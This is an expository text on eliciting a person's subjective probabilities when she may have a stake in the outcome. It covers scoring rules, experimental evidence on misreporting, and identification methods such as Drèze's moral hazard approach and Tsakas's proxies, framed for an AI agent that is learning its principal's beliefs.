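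Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, objects to the requirement, saying it makes no sense to assume that the same outcomes are available in every state when there is a risk of death or serious injury. He instead lets each state have its own range of outcomes, and gives an outcome the same utility in every state where it is available. This same-utility condition alone doesn't help with Mr Smith, because after the redescription no outcome is available both when his wife lives and when she dies.

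Baccelli also objects that redescription rules out too much. It removes every case of state-dependent utility by definition, including ones that insurance economists study without difficulty, such as a person who values money differently depending on her health. Redescription also means the cautious and ascetic husbands no longer violate Savage's postulates, so an observer loses the two warning signs available from choices.

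The same trade-off arises beyond this example. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) point out that decision theorists get much of their power from states that settle every uncertainty, but specifying states so fully can make preferences unobservable. They propose working with *contingencies*, which may leave some uncertainty open but allow preferences to be observed, at least in principle. In complicated situations, an analyst has to give up either complete states or observability. An agent that learns from its principal's actual choices can't easily give up observability, so it has to look for a stake in other ways.

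### Signs that a principal has a stake

Some of these signs are in the principal's circumstances and some are in her choices. An agent should check her circumstances even if her choices look perfectly consistent, because the downhearted husband's choices look consistent too.

- **The event would change her life.** It affects her health, her family, her job or something else she cares about, such as who governs her country.
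- **The event would change her finances or what money buys.** She may own shares or a business whose value depends on it, or it may move prices or exchange rates.
- **Her bets imply different probabilities for different prizes.** If she switches events when the prize grows, her attitude to risk may depend on what happens. If she switches when the prize is in another currency, at most one of the two currencies can have a constant value to her.
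- **She turns down free money.** A ticket that can only pay should never be worth less than nothing to someone who values money in every state.
- **She does not care what she would receive in an event that other people think could happen.** She may be sure that it won't, or she may expect to be past caring.

The agent should also check whether the principal can influence the event, because such influence makes her bets misleading even if she has no stake in the outcome. In Baccelli's example, an archer offered \$100 if he misses a target may accept because he can miss on purpose, not because he doubts his aim. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the bets of someone who can influence the event can still fit Savage's framework, so consistent choices do not rule out such influence.

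## Asking the principal for probabilities

If an agent can't reliably infer its principal's beliefs from her bets, it can ask her for a probability. The simplest way is an unpaid question, such as "How likely is it to rain tomorrow, from 0 to 100%?" She has no financial reason to lie, but none to think hard either, and she may care how her answer looks. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, gives the example of a salesperson who wants to appear more confident than he is.

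Economists often pay people for accurate probability reports, but an obvious payment rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a principal reports the chance of rain as a percentage and earns that number in dollars if it rains, or \$100 minus that amount if it doesn't. If she thinks rain is 70% likely, she expects to earn 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = \$58 on average by reporting 70%, and \$70 by reporting 100%.

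### The quadratic scoring rule

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which a risk-neutral person with no other stake in the outcome expects to earn the most by reporting her true probability. The oldest is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It makes a deduction proportional to the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports a probability $q$ of rain and the most she can earn is \$100, she receives $100 \times [1-(1-q)^2]$ dollars if it rains and $100 \times [1-q^2]$ if it stays dry. A report of 70% pays \$91 if it rains and \$51 if it stays dry.

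Let $p$ be the probability she really gives to rain. Her expected payment, as a fraction of the maximum, is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero if she tells the truth and negative otherwise. The incentive to avoid small misreports is weak, since a report 10 percentage points off costs her only \$1 on average.

This calculation averages dollars, so it assumes she is risk-neutral. Suppose instead that the utility of $x$ dollars is $\sqrt{x}$ and she thinks rain is 90% likely. An honest report pays \$99 if it rains but only \$19 if it doesn't. By reporting 83% she would receive about \$97 or \$31, giving up \$2 in the likely case for \$12 in the unlikely one. Her best report maximises

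$$0.9\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} + 0.1\sqrt{1-q^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-q)}{\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2}} = \frac{0.1\,q}{\sqrt{1-q^2}}$$

which holds at $q \approx 0.834$. She therefore reports a belief of 0.9 as about 0.83 and, by symmetry, a belief of 0.1 as about 0.17. An agent that took her reports at face value would think she was less sure than she is.

One remedy, which Healy traces to a 1971 article by Savage, is to keep the payments small. This works if the principal's utility is close to a straight line over small sums. It would not help the person above, because dividing every payment by 100 divides all her utilities by 10 and does not change which report is best for her.

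Another remedy is to correct the reports afterwards. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, asked people about statements they were unsure of, such as that it snowed in Amsterdam in March 1861. They also asked the same people about events with known odds, which shows how each person's reports differ from the probabilities she has in mind. If someone reports 83% for an event that she knows is 90% likely, we can read her other reports of 83% as beliefs of 90%. We don't need to know why she shades her reports, as long as she shades them in the same way for both kinds of question.

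The correction fails if several beliefs lead to the same report, because no correction can then recover the belief from the report. According to *Lossed in translation*, an article on people who are especially averse to losses, 93 participants in this experiment faced known probabilities between 0.05 and 1, and 15.3% of their reports were exactly one half, more than three times as many as there should have been. A report of one half pays the same whatever happens, so it may attract people with a range of moderate beliefs.

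### Paying in chances of a prize

The *binarized scoring rule* removes the effect of risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, made it popular, though the idea is older. With a prize of \$8, her chance of winning is $1-(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. She ends up with either \$8 or nothing, so her expected utility is

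$$u(0) + [u(8)-u(0)] \times (\text{her overall chance of winning})$$

Anyone who prefers \$8 to nothing wants the largest overall chance of getting the \$8, and by the formula above that chance is largest when $q=p$. The person with the square-root utility would now report 0.9.

An experimenter can apply the rule without showing anyone a formula. He draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The participant wins if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one.

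The rule assumes that she can combine her own uncertainty about rain with the odds of the lottery into one overall chance. Healy notes that most experiments outside scoring rules suggest people do not do this reliably, but the evidence for scoring rules is better. Hossain and Okui found that participants' reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found that paying people in lottery chances made them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

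*Matching probabilities* make this step unnecessary. The participant sees a list of 100 choices. In row 1 she chooses between \$8 if it rains and a 1% chance of \$8. In row 2 the chance is 2%, and so on. She should take the bet on rain in the early rows and the lottery in the later ones, and the row where she switches gives her probability. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the choice she made in it.

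Suppose she thinks rain is 70% likely but switches after row 60. If the experimenter picks row 65, she gets a 65% chance of the prize instead of a bet she thinks has a 70% chance. Lying doesn't make her better off in any row. She only has to pick the option she prefers in each row, so she never has to work out an overall chance. Experimenters sometimes ask her to name the switching point instead of filling in the list. This version is called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, after the economists who devised it to measure what people would pay for things.

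Holt and Smith (2016) compared three ways of asking participants for probabilities they had worked out from evidence: a menu of lottery choices, a BDM procedure and the quadratic rule. The menu produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than the other two.

### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people report honestly in practice. They told participants a probability and asked them to report it back, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn. The screen showed the chance that it had picked the red one, such as 3 in 10, and participants marked their own estimate on a slider for a chance to win \$8. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment.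 All versions told participants that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning, but they differed in what else participants learned.

| What participants learned | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report, shown on screen | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
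| A description in words of how the draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing beyond the assurance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People misreported a probability they had just read almost twice as often when they could see what each report would pay. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false reports from people who could see the payments lay between the true probability and 50%.

Misreporting can be attractive because it improves the chance of winning in the less likely case and lowers the overall chance only slightly. Someone who believes the urn is red with 80% probability but reports 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if it is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. One participant wrote that he mostly stayed near 50–50 because that won the prize 75% of the time whichever urn it was. Participants' attitudes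 to risk did not predict who misreported. This fits the theory that the rule removes the effect of risk aversion, but it leaves the misreporting unexplained.

Two further tests suggested that the incentives led to false reports. In one, participants learned their chances of winning only after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the other, 162 people chose directly among the rule's pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

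A bias towards the middle can hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition in which participants estimate their chance of winning an arithmetic tournament. Among people who had only the assurance, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women of equal ability did. Among those who saw the incentives, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

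A shaded report could also reverse an agent's decision. In the insurance example, the agent should buy if the true chance of recovery is lower than the wife believes. Suppose she had no stake and believed the chance was 80%, and the agent learned that it was 75%. The agent should buy, but it would refuse if she had shaded her report to 70%.

Researchers disagree about how general this bias is. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. But Healy and Kagel did not find it in a new experiment, reported in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They paired participants, who had to agree on a report, and read the pairs' chat messages for signs of deliberate distortion. When participants worked alone on an easy question with a correct answer of 60%, 96.6% answered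 correctly under the binarized rule, compared with 91.7% using a matching list and 92.1% with only an assurance.

The chats contained very little discussion of how to game the payment rules. Some pairs under the binarized rule experimented with the on-screen payoff calculator, mostly when they had no idea of the answer. One pair put the chance that a student knew the capital of Australia at 90%, then raised it to 100% because the calculator showed a better chance of winning. Healy and Kagel also tried the rule from the start of this section that rewards exaggeration. Only one of more than 30 participants mentioned that incentive in the chat, and their partner dismissed it. These results are reassuring about people's honesty, but they also suggest that the payment rule does little to produce it.

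Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh results came partly from the slider, which invites inexact answers, and partly from payoff figures that changed whenever participants moved it. The slider alone can't explain the differences between the Pittsburgh groups, because they all used one, but the changing figures might. Either way, Healy would explain the payment rule in the instructions and leave the details off the screen where people answer. In the Pittsburgh experiment, a description in words did little harm.

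Partly because of the Pittsburgh findings, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) used a simpler payment in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, giving \$3 for any answer within three percentage points of the correct probability. An agent can rarely do this, because it would have to know the correct probability of a one-off event. But it can ask a coarser question, as Danz and colleagues suggest, such as whether the principal thinks the chance is above 30%. An agent that buys insurance for the wife needs only this kind of answer.

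### Does payment improve the answers?

The evidence on whether payment improves the probabilities people report is mixed. Among the studies that Healy lists in favour of payment, some found that it made people's predictions of other players' behaviour more accurate, and several found that it reduced noise. Without payment, people more often defaulted to 50% or 100%. But a 2015 comparison by Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that, without payment, the probabilities people gave to an event and to its opposite more often added up to 100%.

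Payment also helps some people more than others. In a 2022 experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening, it reduced errors among people with a basic grasp of how to revise probabilities. Among people without that grasp, it made no difference when they needed to revise their estimate and made their answers worse when the new information was irrelevant.

Paying people at all may matter more than tying their pay to accuracy. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, found that people who received a flat fee also made an effort and gave good judgments. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online, where experimenters have less chance to explain complicated rules. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, simply asking people did at least as well as the binarized rule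 or BDM.

An agent can therefore reasonably default to asking for probabilities without paying for accuracy when the principal has no reason to mislead it. But most of these experiments used urns, quizzes and games, where participants cared little about the event itself.

### When the question interferes with a choice

Paying someone to report a belief can change the choice that the belief is about. One way is through *hedging*, as when someone who has bet on rain and is also paid for a forecast understates the chance of rain so that she earns more from the forecast if she loses the bet. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Blanco and colleagues as evidence that people hedge in some problems. Healy cites the same study as finding no hedging in one particular game, and cites another study that found very little. Experimenters can prevent hedging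 by randomly picking either the choice or the forecast and paying only for that one.

That precaution is not enough if the question is about the choice itself. Suppose a quiz question has three answers, and a participant thinks A and B are equally likely to be right and knows that C is wrong. The experimenter pays a prize for a right answer and also uses the quadratic rule to pay for her estimate of the chance that her answer is right. If she picks A and reports 50%, she earns 75% of the maximum for her estimate. If she picks C and reports zero, she earns all of it. She therefore earns more on average by answering wrongly on purpose if the maximum for her estimate is more than twice the prize.

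Matching probabilities avoid this, because if she reports honestly, her overall chance of winning the prize is $(1+p^2)/2$, where $p$ is now the chance that her answer is right. Her chance of winning is 62.5% with A and 50% with C, so the better answer also gives her a better chance of winning the prize for the estimate.

Pęski and Stewart study when a payment scheme can reward an honest report without distorting the original choice. They prove that such a scheme always exists for questions about the payoff a person expects from her choice and about her expected regret, meaning how much she would pay to swap her choice for whatever turns out to be best. There is often no such scheme for asking how likely her choice is to turn out best.

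For example, the walker from the first section rightly takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, because getting wet would be so unpleasant. But there is a 70% chance that leaving it at home would have turned out better, so a matching list that paid her when her choice turned out best would tempt her to leave it. With only two options, the agent can avoid this problem by asking for the chance of rain, which gives it the same information, but with more options there may be no payment scheme that works.

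On a test with several questions, an experimenter can ask participants what score they expect, or how much they expect to improve between the two halves, without distorting their test answers, provided that the payment for the prediction is small enough relative to the payment for the test. Asking for the chance of scoring above some cutoff does distort their test answers. As an extreme example, suppose the test asks the same four-option question four times. A participant who gives a different answer each time is sure to get exactly one right, so she can truthfully report a 100% chance of scoring above zero. But her expected score would be higher if she gave her best guess all four times.

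These results assume that the person asking knows the payoff of each choice in every state. An agent usually doesn't know this about its principal, because it is still trying to learn how much she values the outcomes. It is safer for the agent to ask about the event than about her choice. Pęski and Stewart show that such questions can always be asked without distorting the choice, though their model assumes that she values the payment equally in every state.

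### What a scoring rule returns when there is a stake

Experimenters can choose at random which part of an experiment to pay for, but an agent can't switch off its principal's stake in her own life. Suppose a dollar is worth $g_1$ to her if an event happens and $g_2$ if it doesn't, and she gives these two states probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$. She is risk-neutral within each state. Under the quadratic rule, the expected utility of reporting $q$ is proportional to

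$$m_1 g_1\,[1-(1-q)^2] + m_2 g_2\,[1-q^2]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m_1 g_1(1-q) = m_2 g_2\,q$, so her best report is

$$q^* = \frac{m_1 g_1}{m_1 g_1 + m_2 g_2}$$

She reports her true odds multiplied by $g_1/g_2$. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she reports her true odds.

Now consider the paralysed man's wife under pair B. She gives him a 10% chance of recovering, and money is worth 81 times as much to her if he does. Her best report is

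$$q^* = \frac{0.1 \times 81}{0.1 \times 81 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{8.1}{9} = 0.9$$

She reports 90% because that report earns her more money in the state where she can enjoy it with him. An observer who assumed she had no stake would infer the same figure from her insurance choices. An agent that used her report to check this inference would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, when the same stake had distorted both.

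The binarized rule gives the same answer. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the amounts by which winning the prize raises her utility in the two states. Her expected utility is then a constant plus

$$m_1 G_1\,[1-(1-q)^2] + m_2 G_2\,[1-q^2]$$

which has the same form as before. If the prize is also worth 81 times as much to her when her husband recovers, she again reports 0.9. Paying in chances removes the effect of risk aversion because there is only one prize, but that prize can still be worth more in one state than in the other.

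Matching probabilities fail too. A bet on recovery adds $m_1G_1$ to her expected utility, and a lottery with a chance $r$ of the prize adds $r(m_1G_1 + m_2G_2)$. She is indifferent between the two when $r$ equals 0.9. Correcting her reports using events with known odds would not help either. If she has no stake in those events, she reports their probabilities accurately, so those reports show no error to correct.

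No formula for paying her based on her report and whether her husband recovers can solve this. Each possible report gives her an act, with one payment or lottery if he recovers and another if he doesn't. Pairs A and B rank all such acts the same way, so they always predict the same report.

A smaller stake distorts her report less. If money were only twice as valuable to her when he recovers, she would report a 10% belief as about 18%. If it were nine times as valuable, she would report 50%.

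Non-monetary stakes can also distort the probabilities people report. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, studied people who were asked to bet on their own performance. Many preferred winning through their own efforts to winning a lottery, so they kept betting on themselves even when their beliefs favored the lottery. The method of matching probabilities overstated their confidence in themselves by 18%.

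Asking the wife without paying her avoids the distortion payment causes, so she might simply answer 10%. But she may have other reasons to shade her answer. If her husband's employer asks, she has a strong reason to say 90%, because her husband's contract depends on her answer.

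## Measuring beliefs when the principal has a stake in the outcome

People often say that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. Drèze gives this as one reason for wanting to separate the two, and an agent that knows more than its principal is in much the same position as the doctor. Bets alone don't allow the separation when the principal may have a stake, but they leave so little open that one more fact can be enough. Suppose money is worth $r$ times as much to the paralysed man's wife if he recovers as it is if he doesn't. Because she is indifferent to the insurance policy, the probability she gives to his recovery must be

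$$p = \frac{9}{9+r}$$

An agent that measures either her belief or $r$ can therefore work out the other. The measurement requires data other than her bets on his recovery.

### Asking her to suppose a probability

We can measure $r$ by fixing the probability ourselves. We ask the wife to suppose that her husband has a 50% chance of recovering, and to say how much she would need to gain if he stays paralysed to make up for losing \$10,000 if he recovers. Under pair A she answers \$10,000, and under pair B she answers \$810,000. It would be more sensible to ask about losing \$10, since few people are risk-neutral over hundreds of thousands of dollars. Her answer would then be \$10 under pair A or \$810 under pair B.

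Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, built a theory of state-dependent preferences. It requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution.

But she may not adopt the probability we give her. Suppose pair B is right, and whenever we name a probability, she uses the midpoint between that number and her own 10%. We could then reach either of two wrong answers, each of which looks reasonable alone. If we say 50%, she uses 30% and asks for about \$347 to offset the loss of \$10, so we would conclude that $r$ is about 35 and that she gives recovery a 21% chance. If we say 80%, she uses 45% and asks for about \$663, so we would conclude that $r$ is about 17 and that she gives recovery a 35% chance.

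Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin made a general version of this criticism in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000). The 1983 theory relies on an arbitrary hypothetical probability, so it does not guarantee that the belief it derives is unique. They preferred a system that Karni and David Schmeidler had devised in 1981, in which the person also ranks lotteries that give different chances of recovery. She might compare these two:

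- a 50% chance that he recovers, and \$200,000 for her if he doesn't
- a 60% chance that he recovers, and \$50,000 for her if he doesn't.

A single set of utilities has to fit all her answers, whatever the chances in the lotteries. No single set would fit the answers of the wife who drifts back towards 10%, so an observer could see that something was wrong. These comparisons also show how much she values his recovery itself, which an observer couldn't learn from any record of her bets.

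The theory also requires her rankings of real bets and of imaginary lotteries to agree within each state. If she is cautious with money in real bets that pay when he stays paralysed, she must be equally cautious in the imaginary lotteries. This helps check whether she takes the questions seriously, but it can't confirm $r$, because $r$ compares one state with the other.

Karni and Mongin hold that the beliefs derived this way are the right ones even if the person's choices would also fit utilities that are the same in every state. The downhearted surgeon is an example. His bets alone suggest that he gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success. But he would say that money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died, and an observer could then work out that he gives the operation an even chance.

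The devastated surgeon is a harder case, because no amount of money would matter to him after her death. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later version of Karni and Schmeidler's result, finds a unique probability only within the set of states where the person prefers some prizes to others. But Baccelli points out that the imaginary lotteries at least reveal the problem. If the surgeon is indifferent to money even when we tell him to suppose that she has died, the observer learns that his bets don't show how likely he thinks her death is.

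Baccelli also explains that if both lotteries give the chance of recovery the wife actually believes, her ranking of them is an ordinary choice. If both give some other chance, her ranking describes what she would choose if she believed that chance. If one gives a 50% chance and the other 60%, her ranking corresponds to no choice between bets, because she can't hold both beliefs at once. He calls these comparisons "impossible choices". Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, describes the preferences as introspective.

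Baccelli does not think this counts against them. He argues that if a person has no influence over an event, any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choice. An agent that relies on such preferences loses the main advantage of observing choices, which is that the principal has something to lose if her choices don't reflect what she wants. The wife could still make herself look optimistic to her husband's employer by saying that money would be worth the same to her either way.

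In two 1999 articles, one by Karni alone and one with Jean-Yves Jaffray, they tried to keep real payments. As Tsakas describes it, their main idea is to assume a limit on how much utility money can add in any state, and then to approximate the person's belief by making the payments larger and larger. The payments soon become too expensive to make, and imaginary ones bring back the doubts about hypothetical answers. Karni and Jaffray also proposed measuring any hidden side payment the person would receive, such as from another insurance policy, and then allowing for it. That would not help with the wife, because her stake in her husband's health is not a sum of money.

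### Letting her change the odds

If the wife can influence her husband's recovery, some of the impossible choices become possible. Suppose he can have a standard or an intensive course of physiotherapy, and she thinks the intensive course gives him a better chance. An observer offers her a bonus of $x$ dollars if he recovers and $y$ dollars if he stays paralysed. If we count a dollar in the second state as 1, the bonus is worth

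$$p\,r\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

A higher chance of recovery makes the bonus more valuable if $rx$ is greater than $y$ and less valuable if $rx$ is smaller. If $rx$ equals $y$, the chance of recovery makes no difference. So the observer can find $r$ by looking for a bonus that she values equally under both courses.

Drèze's test for this uses equal-chance lotteries. A fair coin decides which course the husband gets, and his wife chooses beforehand whether the bonus comes with the standard course or the intensive one. The observer keeps $x$ at \$10 and changes $y$ until she is indifferent between the two options, which happens at \$10 under pair A and \$810 under pair B. She would give the same answers to the hypothetical question, but here she makes a choice that someone could carry out, although few people would let a coin decide a husband's treatment. The observer doesn't have to know how much she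 thinks the intensive course helps.

Economists call Drèze's method the moral hazard approach because "moral hazard" is their term for a person's ability to affect an event she has bet on or insured against. Influence like the archer's makes ordinary bets a misleading measure of a person's beliefs, but Drèze's method uses it as evidence of those beliefs.

With more than two states, the person needs more ways to shift the odds. Drèze describes a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that brings down his mast. A volunteer crew would make a storm less likely to bring down the mast, but would not change the chance of meeting one. Tomorrow's forecast will change that chance. An observer can use the crew to compare the value of money in the two storm states, and the forecast to compare its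 value with and without a storm. In general, the actions and forecasts must supply as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no set is a weighted combination of the others.

The method requires that an action change the odds without changing what money is worth in each state. If the intensive course left the wife too exhausted to enjoy spending anything, she would prefer to have the bonus with the standard course for that reason, and the observer would get $r$ wrong. Drèze also assumes that the probabilities of the various forecasts are known. He accepts that many situations, perhaps most, will not offer enough variation to separate beliefs from utilities completely. Tsakas notes that the approach cannot measure beliefs about facts that are already settled, such as the result of a completed operation, because nobody can influence them.

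### Watching how decisions respond to information

New information also changes a person's beliefs, so a method can use it instead of influence. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) uses how often someone makes each choice when an observer does not see the information behind it. According to the summary of an earlier talk, UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), Lu assumes that the person updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and that the information changes her beliefs but not her tastes.

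A simplified example shows how this can work. A loan officer runs a credit check that flags 80% of the applicants who would default and 20% of those who would repay. He refuses everyone it flags and lends to everyone else. An observer knows how accurate the check is but sees only that the officer refuses 32% of applicants. If $d$ is the share he expects to default, then

$$0.8\,d + 0.2\,(1-d) = 0.32$$

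and $d$ is 0.2. After a flag, the officer should therefore think that the applicant has an even chance of defaulting. Suppose he would be just willing to lend to a flagged applicant if repayment would bring a profit of \$3,000 and default would lose \$1,000. The observer can conclude that a dollar lost through default matters three times as much to him as a dollar of profit.

Lu shows that one set of choices is enough if the observer knows how accurate the information is. Otherwise, the observer needs choices made with two kinds of information, one strictly more informative than the other. Lu suggests using the method to detect bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where the same person makes many similar decisions.

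This method can't be used for the wife, because there is no long run of cases like her husband's. Even for the loan officer, it assumes that flags appear about as often as he expects. If he wrongly believed that 40% of applicants would default, the check would still flag 32% of them, and the observer would still attribute a belief of 20% to him.

### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas measures the belief instead of $r$, and needs only two reports about a single event. He asks the wife about a *proxy*, a second uncertain fact that is related to her husband's recovery but does not matter to her once she knows whether he has recovered. In the main example, the husband takes part in a drug trial. He has a 50% chance of getting a promising new drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which he received. We ask her two questions:

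- If he recovers, how likely is it that he got the drug?
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he got the drug?

We can reward accuracy with an ordinary scoring rule that pays for her answer to the first question if he recovers and for her answer to the second if he doesn't. Money may be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but this multiplies her payoff from every possible answer to the first question by 81, so her best answer is still the honest one. She can't hedge between the questions because she receives only one of the payments.

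The proxy has to meet four conditions:

1. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug or the placebo.
2. Some result of the proxy would tell her nothing about his chances. Here it is the placebo. If she learned that he had received it, she would go back to the belief she held before anyone mentioned a trial, which is the belief we want.
3. There is a known probability for the proxy, and she accepts it.
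4. She thinks the proxy and his recovery are related, so her answers to the two questions differ. With more than two states, the proxy must have at least as many results as there are states, and her answers for the different states must be linearly independent.

Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks he is to recover. We know that it is 50%. If $\lambda$ is the chance of recovery she has in mind now that he is in the trial, then

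$$0.8\,\lambda + 0.4\,(1-\lambda) = 0.5$$

so $\lambda$ is 0.25. This gives us her probabilities for all four combinations:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he got the placebo, she gives him a 0.05 / 0.50 = 10% chance of recovering. That is her original belief, and the formula at the start gives $r = 81$. So pair B is right, even though her insurance choices and her paid reports about his recovery both suggested a belief of 90%.

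Small errors in her answers make a noticeable difference:

| Drug, if he recovers | Drug, if he stays paralysed | Implied belief | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 81 |
| 80% | 45% | 6% | 149 |
| 80% | 35% | 13% | 59 |
| 65% | 45% | 17.5% | 42 |

In the last row, she has moved both answers halfway towards 50%, much as some participants in the Pittsburgh experiment shifted their reports. If she answered 80% and 50%, the implied belief would be zero.

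The errors are far worse if she thinks the drug hardly works. Suppose she believes it raises his chances only from 10% to 12%. Her exact answers would be about 54.5% and 49.4%. If she rounded them to 55% and 49%, we would infer a belief of 15%, and if she rounded the second to 50%, we would infer zero. So a good proxy has to be strongly related to the event.

Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable, which econometricians use when they can defend an assumption about another variable but not about the one that interests them. It is much easier to believe that the wife doesn't mind which group her husband was in, once she knows how he is, than that she has no stake in his recovery. But choices can't confirm any of the first three conditions, and each could fail. The drug might have side effects that she would worry about even if he recovered. She might think that a placebo helps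 patients who believe they are getting the drug, or she might not believe the stated odds.

If one proxy looks doubtful, we can choose another. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery but nothing else. Here we don't need to correct for a placebo, because the existence of the gene doesn't change the husband's overall chances. Her belief is $\lambda$, so the same answers of 80% and 40% would imply a belief of 25%. We must therefore specify which result of the proxy, if any, leaves her original belief unchanged.

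We can also construct a proxy. In one of Tsakas's designs, several doctors, medical students or AI tools predict whether the husband will recover. The experimenter puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis, then adds equal numbers of green and red dummy balls. He draws a ball, which is green, and tells the wife what share of the green balls represent real predictions. He then asks how likely it is that this ball represents a real prediction, first if her husband recovers and then if he stays paralysed. If the share is 50% and she answers 80% and 40%, the calculation is the same as for the drug. She doesn't have to think the predictions are accurate, only that they contain some information. An AI agent could use this design easily, since it often has forecasts to put in the urn.

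Tsakas suggests similar designs for voters who care who wins an election and for financial analysts who may secretly own the stock they forecast. The economist Michael Thaler used a somewhat similar idea in an experiment on whether people trust news that suits their politics.

The questions are hard to answer because the wife has to imagine that her husband has recovered and then reason backwards to the drug, and people often make mistakes with both steps. Tsakas leaves these problems to experimenters, along with the risk that complicated payments distort the answers. In an earlier version of the paper, he suggests using other questions to estimate how a person misjudges new information and correcting her answers accordingly, as Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues did for reports about known odds.

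### When people do not maximise expected utility

All this assumes that the principal has one probability for each state and maximises expected utility. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that if the principal is unsure of the probabilities, ordinary choices can sometimes reveal both her beliefs and her utilities.

His simplest example is a person who buys health insurance and judges each policy by the worst that could happen. She considers every probability of injury possible, so she wants to be equally well off whether or not she is injured. Suppose she has \$100,000, can choose any amount of cover, and picks a policy that would leave her with \$140,000 if she were injured and \$90,000 if she weren't. We can infer that she finds these two outcomes equally good. We could not infer this from an expected-utility maximiser's purchase, because such a person might accept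 being worse off in a state she thought unlikely.

For a broad family of such models, Mononen proves that a person's choices fully identify her beliefs and the relative value of money in different states exactly when her uncertainty is *full-dimensional*. Roughly, she must be unsure how likely each state is relative to every other. If she is unsure whether her husband will recover but certain that a full recovery is twice as likely as a partial one, her choices don't reveal how much more a dollar is worth to her after a full recovery than after a partial one. Expected utility is the extreme case in which she has no such uncertainty.

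The result can be hard to use even when the condition seems to hold. Suppose the wife thinks her husband's chance of recovery is between 5% and 20%, and judges each policy by whichever probability makes it look worst. She wants him to recover so much that any ordinary policy looks worst at 5%. She would therefore choose as if she were certain that the chance was 5%, and we again could not separate her belief from the value of money. To learn more, we would have to offer her so much money that she would be just as happy with him paralysed.

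Departing from expected utility does not by itself solve the problem either. Tsakas lists Mononen's paper and *On the robustness of indeterminacy in subjective probability* (2020) as work that resolves it in some cases, but cites Karni's *On the indeterminacy of the representation of beliefs by probabilities* (2020) for others where it persists. An agent should not assume that its principal's departures from expected utility will reveal her beliefs unless it knows what kind they are.

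### Choosing a method

For a one-off event that the principal can't influence, such as an illness or an election, a proxy is the best choice if the agent can find one that the principal thinks is closely related to the event. A hypothetical question about money is a useful second measurement because it can go wrong for different reasons. To answer it, she has to set her own belief aside, whereas the proxy requires her to reason backwards from the event. If the wife's answers about the drug implied a belief of 10% and she also asked for about \$810 to offset a loss of \$10, the agent would have good reason to trust both results.

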